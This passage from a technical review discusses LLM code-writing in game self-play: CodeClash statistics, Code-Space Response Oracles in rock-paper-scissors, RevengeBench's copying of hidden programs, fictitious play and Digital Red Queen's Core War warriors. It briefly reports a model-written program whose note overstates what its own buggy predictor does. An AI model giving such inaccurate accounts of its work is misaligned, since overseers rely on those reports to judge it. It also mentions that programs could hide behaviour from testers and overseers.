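Each model played 20 tournaments (300 rounds) in the transparency test, and the default setting has the same number for these pairings in each arena. If the rounds were independent, the change in GPT-5's win rate would have a standard error of 3.7 points. Its gain of 7.8 points would be about twice that, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance.

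The rounds are not independent, because each model carries its program over from one round to the next. Yang and colleagues report that in most arenas, players tend to win either nearly all or almost none of the rounds in a tournament.

The comeback rates give a rough idea of how strongly rounds depend on one another. If a model wins a share p of its rounds, and r is the correlation between one round and the next, then it wins a share p(1 − r) of the rounds that follow a loss. For o3, 0.26 = 0.65 × (1 − r), so r is 0.6. That is probably too high for a single pairing in a single arena, because the figures for o3 mix strong and weak opponents. Rounds further apart are also probably less correlated, so 0.3 and 0.5 are plausible values to try for the average correlation within a tournament.

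With 15 rounds in a tournament and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of a win rate is 1 + 14ρ times what it would be with independent rounds. This gives the following standard errors for the change in each model's win rate, in percentage points:

| Average correlation | Equivalent number of independent rounds | GPT-5 (+7.8) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (−1.8) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (−5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
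| 0 | 300 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 58 | 8.4 | 9.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 10.0 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5's change runs from about −9 to +24 points. None of the three changes is larger than its standard error, so chance could easily account for all of them. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true change of 7.8 points would require about 90 tournaments per pairing in each setting, rather than the 10 that Yang and colleagues ran.

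### Putting the opponents' code in the prompt

In CodeClash, both sides keep changing. Policy-space response oracles avoid this by keeping the stored opponents fixed while the learner prepares a response. In *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies in Games*, Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues (2025) put a language model into that loop. They called the result LLM-PSRO and demonstrated it on checkers.

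In each round, the system turns the equilibrium mixture into a "Mixture Bot", a program that picks one of the stored programs at random before each game, using the equilibrium probabilities. The language model receives the Mixture Bot's full code, including every program inside it, and has to write a program that beats it. The model therefore sees every possible opponent and its probability, but not which one will play a given game. The system asks for several candidates, tests each over 1,000 games against the Mixture Bot, and adds the best one to the population.

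Bachrach and colleagues ran this process 20 times, for five rounds each, with CodeLlama-7b, a small open model. Each run started with three programs that the model had written without any information about an opponent, and ended with eight. If the new programs had been no stronger, the original three would have held about three eighths of the equilibrium probability. They held about a quarter, which suggests that the new programs were stronger.

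This doesn't show that reading the code helped, because no comparison group wrote programs without seeing it. The selection step could produce the same result even if the model ignored the opponents' code. If strength were a single scale, the best of ten candidates would be stronger than one fresh attempt 10 times in 11. The programs were also evaluated only against others in the population, so we don't know how they would do against outsiders.

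### Code, a description or nothing

Hennes and colleagues built on LLM-PSRO with Code-Space Response Oracles (CSRO) and did vary what the model sees. Over 20 iterations of the loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote programs to play repeated rock-paper-scissors. Its prompt contained the stored opponents' source code, a prose description of what that code does, or nothing about the opponents. The researchers then tested the final equilibrium mixture against the 43 competition programs, none of which had been in the training population.

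They used three scores. With u(π, π′) as the average number of points that agent π wins from program π′ over 1,000 throws:

- Population return is the average of u(π, π′) over the 43 programs.
- Population exploitability is −u(π, π′) for the program that does best against the agent.
- The aggregate score is the population return minus the population exploitability.

The aggregate score gives an agent's worst result as much weight as its average over all 43 programs. For example, an agent that beat 42 of the programs by 200 points each and lost to the last by 600 would have a return of about 181, an exploitability of 600 and an aggregate score of about −419. An agent that played at random would score about zero on all three.

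Hennes and colleagues also varied how many tries the model had. In the single-attempt version, the loop adds whatever program the model writes first. In the version with refinement, the system plays the program against the current mixture. If it loses on average, the model gets the score and tries again, up to ten times, and the system keeps a new version only if it scores higher. The following results are for prompts that included all the opponents with any weight in the mixture, averaged over five runs:

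| Attempts | What the model saw of its opponents | Return | Exploitability | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Nothing | 135.3 ± 10.2 | 614.2 ± 60.8 | −478.9 ± 70.2 |
| Single | Source code | 166.6 ± 26.1 | 220.9 ± 92.7 | −54.3 ± 118.7 |
| Single | Description | 130.2 ± 15.4 | 66.7 ± 25.9 | 63.5 ± 11.4 |
| With refinement | Source code | 167.7 ± 20.4 | 83.2 ± 27.4 | 84.5 ± 26.1 |
| With refinement | Description | 99.3 ± 29.9 | 31.6 ± 12.4 | 67.7 ± 21.4 |

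Hennes and colleagues don't define their ± figures, but these must be standard errors. Among five runs, none can be more than two standard deviations from the average, and some of the best runs they report are more than three times the ± figure away from it.

Showing the model nothing had the clearest effect. Its agents still won 135 points from the average opponent, about as many as the agents whose prompts contained descriptions, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could evidently write rock-paper-scissors programs that beat ordinary ones without any help. But in their worst match these agents lost 614 points out of a possible 1,000, probably because the prompt was the same at every iteration and the model kept writing similar programs with similar weaknesses. When the model can see the stored programs, it can write one that beats them, and the next program then has to deal with that new opponent.

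This comparison doesn't isolate the value of source code, or even of a description, because the model wrote each agent in the "nothing" group in a single attempt and so also received no scores. Hennes and colleagues didn't run a group in which the model got scores and could refine its agents but had no information about the opponents' strategies. That would show whether the model needs to know how its opponents play or could do as well by trial and error.

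The results also don't settle whether code or a description is better. In a single attempt, the description leads by 118 points on the aggregate score, but the standard error of that difference is about 119. Scores with code varied widely between runs, with a best of 112.6 and an average of −54.3. Hennes and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a model to work out a best response to a large body of code in one pass, and that a summary is easier to use. That is plausible, but five runs are too few to confirm it.

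With refinement, their main comparison is an aggregate of 122.1 ± 9.8 for code against 67.7 ± 21.4 for descriptions. However, the code prompts included only the five most heavily weighted opponents, while the description prompts included all of them. When both groups saw all the opponents, code led by 84.5 to 67.7, a gap of half a standard error. A shorter version that Hennes and colleagues presented at AAMAS 2026 compares 122.1 with 67.7 without mentioning the different opponent filters, and omits the single-attempt results for code and for no information.

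The two groups may also have received much the same information, since the comments in the source code describe the strategy in prose. Removing the comments would make the comparison cleaner.

### Agents that never saw any code

Agents without access to source code have done at least as well on this test. Hennes and colleagues quote an aggregate score of 148.5 for an agent that learned by contextual regret minimisation, which shifts towards actions that would have done better in similar situations. They also tested a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that predicts the opponent's next throw from the throws so far, and it scored 126.0. Chinchilla, an older 70-billion-parameter model, scored 155.2 at the same task.

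The two language models must be called for every throw, or 1,000 times a match, while a CSRO program needs no calls once a language model has written it. Because the methods differ, the scores can't be attributed to what each agent saw. The scores do show that an agent can do well in this game by watching its opponent during play.

A neural network trained in the ordinary version of the loop, without seeing any code, scored −532.1, far worse than random play. It also learned in a completely different way, so the lack of code alone may not explain its low score.

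### Which opponents to show

The population grows by one program at each iteration, and full source code soon fills a prompt. Hennes and colleagues tried two rules for shortening it. The "top five" rule includes the five opponents with the highest probability in the equilibrium mixture. The "minimum support" rule includes only opponents whose probability exceeds a threshold. These are the aggregate scores for each combination:

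| Attempts and format | All opponents in the mixture | Top five | Minimum support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, code | −54.3 ± 118.7 | 30.9 ± 51.0 | 7.4 ± 45.0 |
| Single, description | 63.5 ± 11.4 | 55.8 ± 40.0 | 46.9 ± 48.9 |
| Refinement, code | 84.5 ± 26.1 | 122.1 ± 9.8 | −125.8 ± 101.6 |
| Refinement, description | 67.7 ± 21.4 | −44.3 ± 105.7 | −26.4 ± 54.2 |

The top-five rule did better than minimum support in three of the four rows. Hennes and colleagues attribute this to the equilibrium often putting nearly all its weight on the newest program, as in the all-paper stage of the rock-paper-scissors example. Minimum support then leaves only one opponent in the prompt, and the model writes a program that beats it but does badly against others. The top-five rule keeps older opponents in the prompt even when their weight is close to zero.

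Refinement may make this worse. The system scores each draft against the same mixture, so when one opponent dominates, both the prompt and the score push the model towards beating only that opponent. This would explain why code with minimum support has the lowest score in the table when the model can refine its programs. The two rules differ by about 2.4 standard errors in that row and by less than one in the other rows.

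Filtering seems to work better with code than with descriptions. With code, the top-five rule had the highest score in both versions, while with descriptions, including everyone worked better. Descriptions are already short, so dropping opponents saves little space and loses information. But with twelve combinations and five runs of each, some patterns like this will appear by chance, and the highest score in the table is probably partly due to luck.

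The ranking also depends on which score is used. Refinement with descriptions of all the opponents had a lower exploitability (31.6) than refinement with code and the top-five rule (37.7), although the difference is well within the error. AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search in which the language model proposes changes to many programs in parallel, also had descriptions in its prompts, and its exploitability was even lower, at 25.2 ± 20.3. However, it won only 50.5 points from the average opponent, so its aggregate score was just 25.4.

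In repeated Leduc hold'em, Hennes and colleagues used only unfiltered descriptions because these had given the lowest exploitability in rock-paper-scissors. We therefore can't tell from the poker results whether source code would have helped. More search with the same information did reduce losses. The average loss to a near-equilibrium opponent fell from 19.6 with a single attempt to 9.8 with refinement and 4.4 with AlphaEvolve.

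### What one program took from its opponents

The program with the highest return in the rock-paper-scissors experiment came from a run with source code and refinement. It won 238.3 points from the average opponent, which would have placed it between second and third in the original competition. Hennes and colleagues print the program in full, so we can see how the model used the code it had read.

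The program contains 32 predictors of the opponent's next throw. Some look for sequences of up to eight throws, some look for cycles, and some assume that the opponent is trying to predict the program. A predictor's score rises when it is correct and fades over time. Its vote is weighted by the fifth power of that score, so doubling the score gives it 32 times the influence.

In the opening note, the model describes the set of predictors as "a strict superset of those used by its competitors". It apparently read the stored programs, adopted their methods and added more. This differs from a best response in the usual sense because it doesn't target a particular weakness. A broad set of predictors is useful against almost any opponent, which may explain why reading a few stored programs could help against 43 others that the model never saw.

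The program chooses randomly only on the first throw, in a tie, or when no predictor has a guess. An opponent that had its source code during a match could run a copy on the same history and predict most of its throws. None of the 43 test programs could do this, so the exploitability scores don't measure this risk.

The model's note also overstates what one part of the code does, calling a predictor named "meta_imitation" the most critical of all. This predictor checks which of several simple methods is working best against the opponent, assumes the opponent is using the same method, and predicts the opponent's throw from that. But if the best method is the one called "reactive", the code looks up the last throw in a different format from the one it was stored in, so it finds nothing and makes no prediction. A reader could find this mistake by studying the source carefully, but would have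 no reason to suspect it from a summary of the note.

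## How much can an agent learn from outcomes and observed play alone?

An agent that cannot see its opponent's source code can still learn from match results and, in some systems, a record of play. If the opponent stays the same, a language model can work out much of its program from these records. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve models could copy hidden game-playing programs. The models closed between 34 and 72 per cent of the gap between a simple starting program and the real one, and the copies helped challengers beat the originals.

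### From a score to a designed test

The simplest feedback is whether the learner won, although Dharna and colleagues also run a baseline with no feedback. A score gives a little more information, and a full record of play gives far more. In 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors, there are three possible results (win, draw or loss), 2,001 possible scores and 3^1000 possible sequences of opponent throws. The result therefore gives at most 1.6 bits (answers to yes-or-no questions), the score at most 11 and the throws at most 1,585.

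A score shows how well a program did, but not what to change. In rock-paper-scissors, an average score of zero over 1,000 rounds could come from 1,000 draws or from 500 wins and 500 losses. Suppose the opponent's throws are fixed, and the learner replaces each of its own throws with the one that beats it. If every round was a draw, the learner now wins every round. If it won half and lost half, the wins become losses and the losses become draws, so its total score is −500.

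A prose summary can explain a failure only if its writer found the cause. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, measured how much this matters in a task with no opponent. A coding agent repeatedly rewrote the program that decides what another model sees when it classifies texts. In every condition, the agent had its earlier programs and their scores. With only these, its programs had a median accuracy of 34.6 per cent. Adding summaries raised the median to 34.9 per cent, while adding full records of each run raised it to 50.0. The best program scored 41.3 per cent with neither addition, 38.7 with summaries and 56.7 with full records.

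*MoMHa* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its search reached a best accuracy of 41.0 per cent with scores alone, 34.9 per cent with summaries added and 57.0 per cent with full records. The paper suggests that the summaries made it harder to tell which of several steps had failed.

Even a full record covers only the situations that came up. A learner can fill some of the gaps by designing a match, for instance by writing an opponent that steers the target into a particular situation. This idea is older than language models. *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) treated an opponent as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states, and inferred its rules from its responses. *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1997) found that deliberately exploring an opponent's behaviour significantly improved such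 a learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

An agent loses points by exploring during a scored match. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) avoids this by letting models play practice games against a hidden strategy before scoring begins.

### Several programs can fit one record

Suppose an opponent throws rock, paper, scissors over and over, while the learner throws paper, scissors, rock and wins every round. The opponent may be repeating a cycle, or it may be following win-stay, lose-shift, a rule that keeps the same throw after a win and moves to the next one in the cycle after a loss. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) considers two versions of this rule, which differ only in whether the player stays or shifts after a tie. The table shows what each program would throw after rock.

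| Opponent's program | After losing | After a tie | After winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | Paper | Paper | Paper |
| Win-stay, lose-shift, shifts after a tie | Paper | Paper | Rock |
| Win-stay, lose-shift, stays after a tie | Paper | Rock | Rock |

The opponent lost every round in the record, so all three programs fit it equally well. Which one the opponent is running could still matter in the next match. Suppose the learner writes a program that assumes a fixed cycle and always plays whatever beats the next throw in it. If both sides open with rock, this program wins every later round against the fixed cycle but loses every later round against the opponent that stays after a tie. The learner's program throws scissors because it expects paper, and the opponent wins by repeating rock. Because it won, the opponent throws rock again, and the same thing happens in the next round.

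The learner could find out which program it faces by giving up a few points. When it expects rock, it can throw rock to force a tie. If the opponent repeats rock, it is the version that stays. If the opponent moves to paper, the learner can deliberately lose a round and see whether the opponent keeps its winning throw. A tie scores one point less than a win, and a loss scores two points less.

### Copying a program from its play

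RevengeBench applies this problem to much longer programs. Rahmani and colleagues collected about 15,000 files that language models had written in CodeClash tournaments, and removed broken programs and near-duplicates. They kept 40 programs for each of five games (BattleSnake, Halite, poker, RoboCode and RobotRumble) and used the 15 highest-rated in each as hidden targets. The 75 targets range from 29 to 443 lines of code.

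A learner has five rounds to copy a target. In each round, it receives records of the target playing 20 other programs and a list of the situations where its current copy would have acted differently. It then has 30 steps to run commands and edit the copy. It can also write up to five test opponents per round and see how the target plays against them.

To measure how close a copy is, Rahmani and colleagues let the target play new matches and check what the copy would have done in each situation:

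D(π̂, π*) = (1/T) Σ d(π̂(sₜ), π*(sₜ))

Here π* is the target, π̂ is the copy, sₜ is the situation at step t, T is the number of steps, and d is the distance between two actions, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1. The target makes all the moves, so a copy can't get a good score by steering the match towards easy situations.

The definition of d depends on the game:

- In BattleSnake, a different direction counts as 1.
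- In Halite, d is the share of board cells with different commands, out of those that either program commands.
- In RobotRumble, each robot counts as 0.5 for the right type of action in the wrong direction and 1 for the wrong type, and d is the average over all robots.
- In RoboCode, d is the average difference across five controls, such as speed and firing power, each scaled by its range.
- In poker, folding when the target doesn't fold counts as 1. Otherwise, d is the difference between the two values of log(1 + b)/log(1 + S), where b is the number of chips the player raises by and S is the player's stack. With a stack of 1,000, raising by 90 instead of 100 gives a distance of about 0.015.

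The main score is the share of the initial distance that the learner closes:

Δ = 1 − D_min/D₀

D₀ is the distance for the simple program the learner starts with, and D_min is the lowest distance it reaches in any round. If the starting program is 0.40 away from the target and the best copy is 0.10 away, Δ is 75 per cent. Using the best round makes the models look better than their final copies would, because 16 to 55 per cent of those copies, depending on the model, were worse than an earlier version.

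GPT-5 closed the most distance, at 71.9 per cent, and GPT-oss-120b closed the least, at 33.8 per cent. Four models scored above 68 per cent. In a further test, GPT-5.5 reached 83 per cent with a different coding tool and more reasoning, so the records contained more information than the twelve models had extracted. Stronger targets were about as hard to copy as weaker ones, but all the targets came from the top of their pools.

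Some of the similarity between copy and target comes from the game itself. As a baseline, Rahmani and colleagues picked five programs at random from the pool and measured how far the closest one was from the target. This distance averaged 0.35 over the five games, compared with 0.15 for GPT-5's copies. But in RoboCode the baseline was 0.10. GPT-5 did slightly better, at 0.08, while GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B all did worse, at 0.16 to 0.19. In RoboCode, a learner with a library of existing programs might therefore do better by starting from the closest one.

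### Watching, testing or reading a summary

Four of the models also did the task without test opponents, and again with only prose summaries of the target's play. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the summaries from a sample of situations in which the copy and the target had acted differently. Hennes and colleagues' descriptions, by contrast, came from the opponents' source code. Two models produced no valid poker program from summaries, so the table below averages the distance over the other four games. Lower distances are better.

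| Learner | Records and its own tests | Records only | Summaries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that raw records are the best source of information. Their results clearly support this for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma, but summaries were about as good as records alone for GPT-5 and better than either alternative for DeepSeek. Much of the difference comes from Halite, where all four models did best with summaries. A Halite move can include commands for hundreds of cells, so a short statement of the target's rules may be easier to use than the raw record. Halite results also vary a lot from run to run, and each model had only one run per target.

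Test opponents helped less than the rock-paper-scissors example might suggest. They reduced the distance by an average of 0.013, with a standard error of about 0.010 across the 20 combinations of model and game. Rahmani and colleagues report an improvement in 16 of the 20 combinations, but according to their published averages, at least five got worse.

Testing helped DeepSeek the most, reducing its distance by 0.052 on average. Part of this reduction may come from a single failed run in poker, where its distance was 0.12 without tests and 0.05 with them. An invalid program counts as a distance of 1, so one failure among 15 targets would raise an average of 0.05 to about 0.11 and produce the large spread that Rahmani and colleagues report for the runs without tests. The gain of 0.08 in BattleSnake is stronger evidence that testing helps, because its standard error is about 0.036 if DeepSeek's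 runs vary as much as Gemma's did when Rahmani and colleagues repeated them.

The tests also differed in quality. In BattleSnake, GPT-5 wrote a cautious snake that would survive long enough to expose the target to many situations. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing. But a learner that sees the target play 20 varied opponents each round already has a broad sample of its behaviour, so even a good test may add little.

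Keeping the conversation from earlier rounds helped a little. Rahmani and colleagues normally let the learner keep its full history, with older observations shortened, and compared this with clearing the history each round. The learner could save notes in its files in both cases. The table shows the share of the initial distance that each model closed.

| Learner | History kept | History cleared | Difference in points |
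|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 67.2% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49.9% | 46.6% | 3.3 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 47.2% | 46.1% | 1.1 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 33.8% | 30.8% | 3.0 |

All four models scored higher with their history, but kept more than 90 per cent of their score without it. A learner that starts each round fresh can recover most of what it needs from its notes, its current copy and the new records.

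### Using the copy to win

An inaccurate copy can still be useful, so Rahmani and colleagues also tested whether having the copy helps a model beat the original. A challenger model wrote a program to play a fixed target and revised it over five rounds of 30 games each. The challenger received either no opponent code, the reconstructed code or the target's true code. All challengers saw their results after each round, so the experiment compares outcomes alone with outcomes plus code. Hennes and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors experiment did not include this comparison.

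The challengers were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-oss-120b, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast. They faced 20 targets, five in each game except poker. The main text reports 540 tournaments, but the appendix reports 720. The reported total of about 81,000 games matches the lower figure (540 × 5 × 30 = 81,000). Three repeats of every combination of challenger, target and type of information would take 900 tournaments, so some combinations must have had fewer.

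All five challengers won least often on average with no opponent code, more often with the reconstructed code and most often with the true code. If the code made no difference and the challengers' results were independent, the chance of all five producing this order would be about 1 in 7,800. Rahmani and colleagues chart the gains but don't give average gains as numbers, even in the appendix, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

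The experiment probably overstates the value of the reconstructed code, because the five targets in each game were the ones the models had copied most accurately. It may also understate the value of the true code, since challengers were prompted to write robust programs and avoid fragile exploits.

Weaker challengers gained more from seeing the targets' true code. The code gave GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini a large advantage at first, but this shrank over the five rounds as they learned to beat the targets from results alone, so the code mostly saved them time. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast barely improved without the code, so their advantage from it lasted. A ceiling effect also limits the gains of stronger challengers, because one that already wins 90 per cent of its games can gain at most 10 percentage points.

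The appendix cites correlations between a challenger's win rate without code and its gain from code as evidence that weaker models gain more. These range from −0.41 to −0.81 for the true code and from −0.43 to −0.66 for the reconstructed code. But each correlation covers a single challenger across the 20 targets, so it shows that a model gains more against targets it struggles with, not that weaker models gain more than stronger ones.

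Part of the correlation is also an artefact of how Rahmani and colleagues calculate the gain, which is the win rate with code minus the win rate without it. Bad luck without code lowers the win rate without code and so raises the gain. If code had no effect and all the variation were luck, the correlation would be about −0.71. Real differences between the targets make the artefact smaller, but it could still account for much of the pattern. The comparison of challengers over the five rounds is better evidence.

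### Why CodeClash gave a less clear result

When Yang and colleagues let CodeClash players read each other's code, no model's win rate changed by more than chance could explain. Both players had this access, so their gains and losses cancelled out. In RevengeBench, only the challenger gets the code, so any benefit appears directly in its win rate. The target also never changes, so a weakness the challenger finds in round one is still there in round five. A CodeClash opponent may have fixed it by then.

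How each system delivers information also matters. RevengeBench puts the opponent's code directly in the challenger's prompt, while CodeClash players have to open the files themselves, which GPT-5 rarely did.

RevengeBench also gives learners more help with match records than CodeClash does. CodeClash players often misread their logs and often skip testing their changes. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked its changes with a simulation or a test in 56 per cent of rounds, GPT-5 in half, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about a fifth. In RevengeBench, software compares the copy with the target after every round and lists where they differ, so the learner doesn't have to find the important moments itself. Designers of self-play systems could provide a similar comparison from ordinary match logs, as long as the logs include what the opponent saw and did.

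Learning from play alone is less reliable. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict its opponent's next action in a repeated game. The model did better when its input included a specification of the opponent. When it had to infer the opponent from the history of play, the benefit of training varied by opponent.

### How long a strategy stays hidden

Rahmani and colleagues point out that their targets don't adapt, react to being tested or try to hide anything. Many learning methods assume the same of their opponents. In fictitious play, for instance, a player estimates its opponent's strategy from how often the opponent has chosen each action. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) notes that this treats the opponent's strategy as fixed when the opponent may be adapting too. If an opponent rewrites its program every round, older records describe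 programs that no longer exist. An opponent that recognises a test could also behave differently during it.

The distance measure also covers only situations that arise in the new matches. A poker program might bluff only when its stack falls below a certain level. If its stack never falls that low in the matches, a copy without the bluff would get a perfect score. The learner could miss such behavior for the same reason, and so could an overseer who relied on match records.

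Within these limits, hiding a fixed program's code delays an opponent in learning its strategy but does not prevent it. The delay can be short, as GPT-5 needed at most five rounds per target, at a cost of one to three dollars. The stored opponents in policy-space response oracles are also fixed, and a learner can play them as often as its budget allows, so hiding their code mainly makes learning slower and more expensive.

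The delay matters more when both sides keep revising their programs, because an agent may have changed its program before its opponent has worked out the old version. The length of the delay depends on the program. An observer may never work out a rule like the one based on the digits of pi, so hiding the code can protect such a program indefinitely.

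## How much of the history of past opponents should an agent see?

An agent that trains only against its newest opponent can forget how to beat older ones and return to strategies it had abandoned. Training against many past opponents reduces this problem, even if the learner never reads their code. There is less evidence on how many of them to show the learner directly, and a long history takes up computing time and prompt space.

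### Why the newest opponent is not enough

Suppose a learner's first program always throws rock, and each new program is the best response to the one before. The second throws paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again, so the cycle repeats forever. Each new program wins every throw against its predecessor, so a designer who tracks only those results sees a perfect record, even though each program loses every throw to the one two steps back.

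Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, makes the learner respond to the whole record instead. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the rule for symmetric games. Let n(j) be the number of times the opponent has made throw j so far, and A(i, j) the points that throw i wins against throw j. The learner picks

the throw i that maximises Σⱼ A(i, j) n(j).

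If both players follow this rule and break ties the same way, they always make the same throw, so one record describes them both. In the table below, ties go to rock first and then to paper. The middle columns show what each throw would have earned against the record so far.

| Step | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Throw chosen | Record afterwards (rock, paper, scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 |
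| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 |
| 5 | −3 | 1 | 2 | Scissors | 1, 3, 1 |
| 6 | −2 | 0 | 2 | Scissors | 1, 3, 2 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | 2 | Scissors | 1, 3, 3 |
| 8 | 0 | −2 | 2 | Scissors | 1, 3, 4 |
| 9 | 1 | −3 | 2 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 |
| 10 | 2 | −4 | 2 | Rock | 2, 3, 5 |

The learner still cycles through the moves in the same order, but each run is two throws longer than the last: one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks, and so on. The runs lengthen because the longer the record, the more throws it takes to change the best response to it. Wang shows that after 9k² throws the counts are exactly 3k² − 2k, 3k² and 3k² + 2k. After 900 throws, for example, the learner has thrown rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. A best response to those frequencies wins only 0.022 points a throw, compared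 with 0.22 after nine throws.

In fictitious play, only the average of the learner's past policies becomes safe. At each step the learner still makes a single predictable throw, with an exploitability of 1. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves that the moves also keep cycling in versions of the game with more throws. A designer therefore has to keep the old policies and pick among them at random, because the newest one alone is no safer than the first.

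Fictitious play can reach an equilibrium that a learner responding only to its newest opponent misses. The difference doesn't show in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where both learners end up making each throw a third of the time because the game treats all three alike. If rock wins two points when it beats scissors and the other wins still earn one, the equilibrium is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. The learner that responds only to its newest opponent still makes each throw a third of the time, so an opponent who always plays rock wins a third of a point per throw on average. Fictitious play moves towards the new equilibrium, and Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it does so in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

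Fictitious play can be slow, however. In rock-paper-scissors, cutting the exploitability to a tenth takes 100 times as many steps. Wang constructs a game with ten options per player in which it takes about 1,000 times as many, regardless of how the players break ties. Policy-space response oracles reached the equal mixture after adding two policies to rock, because the method solves the payoff table instead of averaging over time. But it has to play every stored policy against every other.

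### Three kinds of history

In fictitious play, the history is a list of throws. In systems that train larger agents, "history" can mean past opponents the learner plays against, past opponents it reads about, or its own earlier attempts.

In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) train simulated robots to wrestle, fence, box and play air hockey against stored copies of themselves. The opponent is the newest copy with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and otherwise an older copy, each equally likely. The learner sees how an old copy moves during the match but doesn't see its network. The final policy won or drew more than half its games against every earlier copy they tested, so it had not forgotten how to play against them.

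A designer can also put past opponents in the learner's prompt, as code or as a description. Code-Space Response Oracles does this, and did best in rock-paper-scissors when the prompt contained the source code of the five most heavily weighted opponents. Opponents in the prompt affect which programs the model writes, and the opponents those programs then play against affect which ones score well.

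*PolicyEvolve* (2025) keeps the learner's own record (its notes, scores and earlier drafts) separate from the opponents. A "global pool" stores the strongest programs as opponents, and a "local pool" stores the drafts and match data for the program the model is currently writing. The system empties the local pool before starting the next program.

### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of opponents that programs trained against without changing the model's prompt. Its system evolves programs, called warriors, for Core War, one of the games in CodeClash. Each warrior has at most 100 instructions and attacks by overwriting the memory its opponents run in.

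Each round produces one new champion, which has to do well against the earlier ones. The system picks a stored warrior at random, and GPT-4.1 mini modifies it. The new version then fights all the past champions at once in the same memory. Each battle has a total of one point per warrior. The simulator awards these points at an even rate throughout the battle, splitting them equally among the warriors still running. In a battle of two, a warrior that crashes its opponent halfway through gets 1.5 points and the loser gets 0.5. The system sorts the warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best of each type.

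The model receives a manual for Redcode, the game's language, with some example programs, and the warrior it has to modify. It doesn't see the opponents' code or the battle results, so the opponents influence the outcome only through the scores that decide which warriors survive.

The model may see a current opponent's code in one indirect way. Each round begins with all the past champions among the stored warriors, so the program the model is modifying may be one of its current opponents. The model couldn't learn this from the prompt as Kumar and colleagues describe it.

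They first used a single opponent at a time, evolving a new warrior over 1,000 iterations to beat each of 294 warriors written by humans. For 96.3 per cent of the human warriors, at least one evolved warrior won or tied. But most evolved warriors could beat little besides the program they had evolved against, and the average one beat or tied only 27.9 per cent of the human warriors.

Kumar and colleagues then ran the full process from 96 different starting warriors and varied K, the number of recent champions that each new warrior had to face. With K = 1 it faced only the previous champion, as in the simple rock-paper-scissors cycle. With K = 3 it faced the last three, and K = 10 was the full version of the system. To look for cycling, they counted sets of three champions in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. K = 10 produced 77 per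 cent fewer of these sets than K = 1.

The system could modify past champions at every value of K, so the difference comes from the opponents used in training. Having past champions available to modify may also have made cycling easier at K = 1, because if an old champion happened to beat the newest one, the system could bring it back with few changes. Part of the fall in cycling could also reflect more ties, since a set of three with a tie in it doesn't count as a cycle.

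Champions also improved against opponents they had not seen in training. Kumar and colleagues tested them against 317 human warriors and found that, on average, the share each champion beat or tied with rose over the rounds at every value of K. Training against one opponent at a time can therefore produce more general warriors if that opponent keeps changing. The inherited champions may also have helped, because a new warrior could start from code that had already survived several different opponents. There is thus clearer evidence that training against many past opponents reduces cycling than that it improves general strength.

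### Different code, similar results

Runs that began with different warriors also produced champions that performed more and more alike. Kumar and colleagues described each champion by its scores against the 317 human warriors, and these scores varied less between the 96 runs as the rounds went on. They found no such change in the source code, which they compared using text embeddings.

Within a run, the scores also changed less from one round to the next. The method itself partly causes this, since adding a tenth opponent changes the mix much less than adding a second. This effect cannot explain why separate runs converged, because agents in one run never played the champions from another.

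The convergence is weak, showing up only in averages over many runs, and the fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The measure records a warrior's results against each opponent but not its tactics, so two warriors with different tactics would look identical if both beat everyone. Some of the convergence could therefore come from the warriors getting stronger.

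The source code of past champions can therefore make a history look more varied than it is. Ten programs that share little text may all lose to the same opponents. Results against a fixed set of outside opponents would be a better guide to which champions are worth keeping.

### Giving the hardest opponents more weight

Digital Red Queen puts all its past champions into the same battle. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each opponent a weight and increases it if the learner struggles against that opponent. Its system, FAMOU, evolves Python programs of 500 to 1,700 lines for a game of capture the flag between two teams of three boats.

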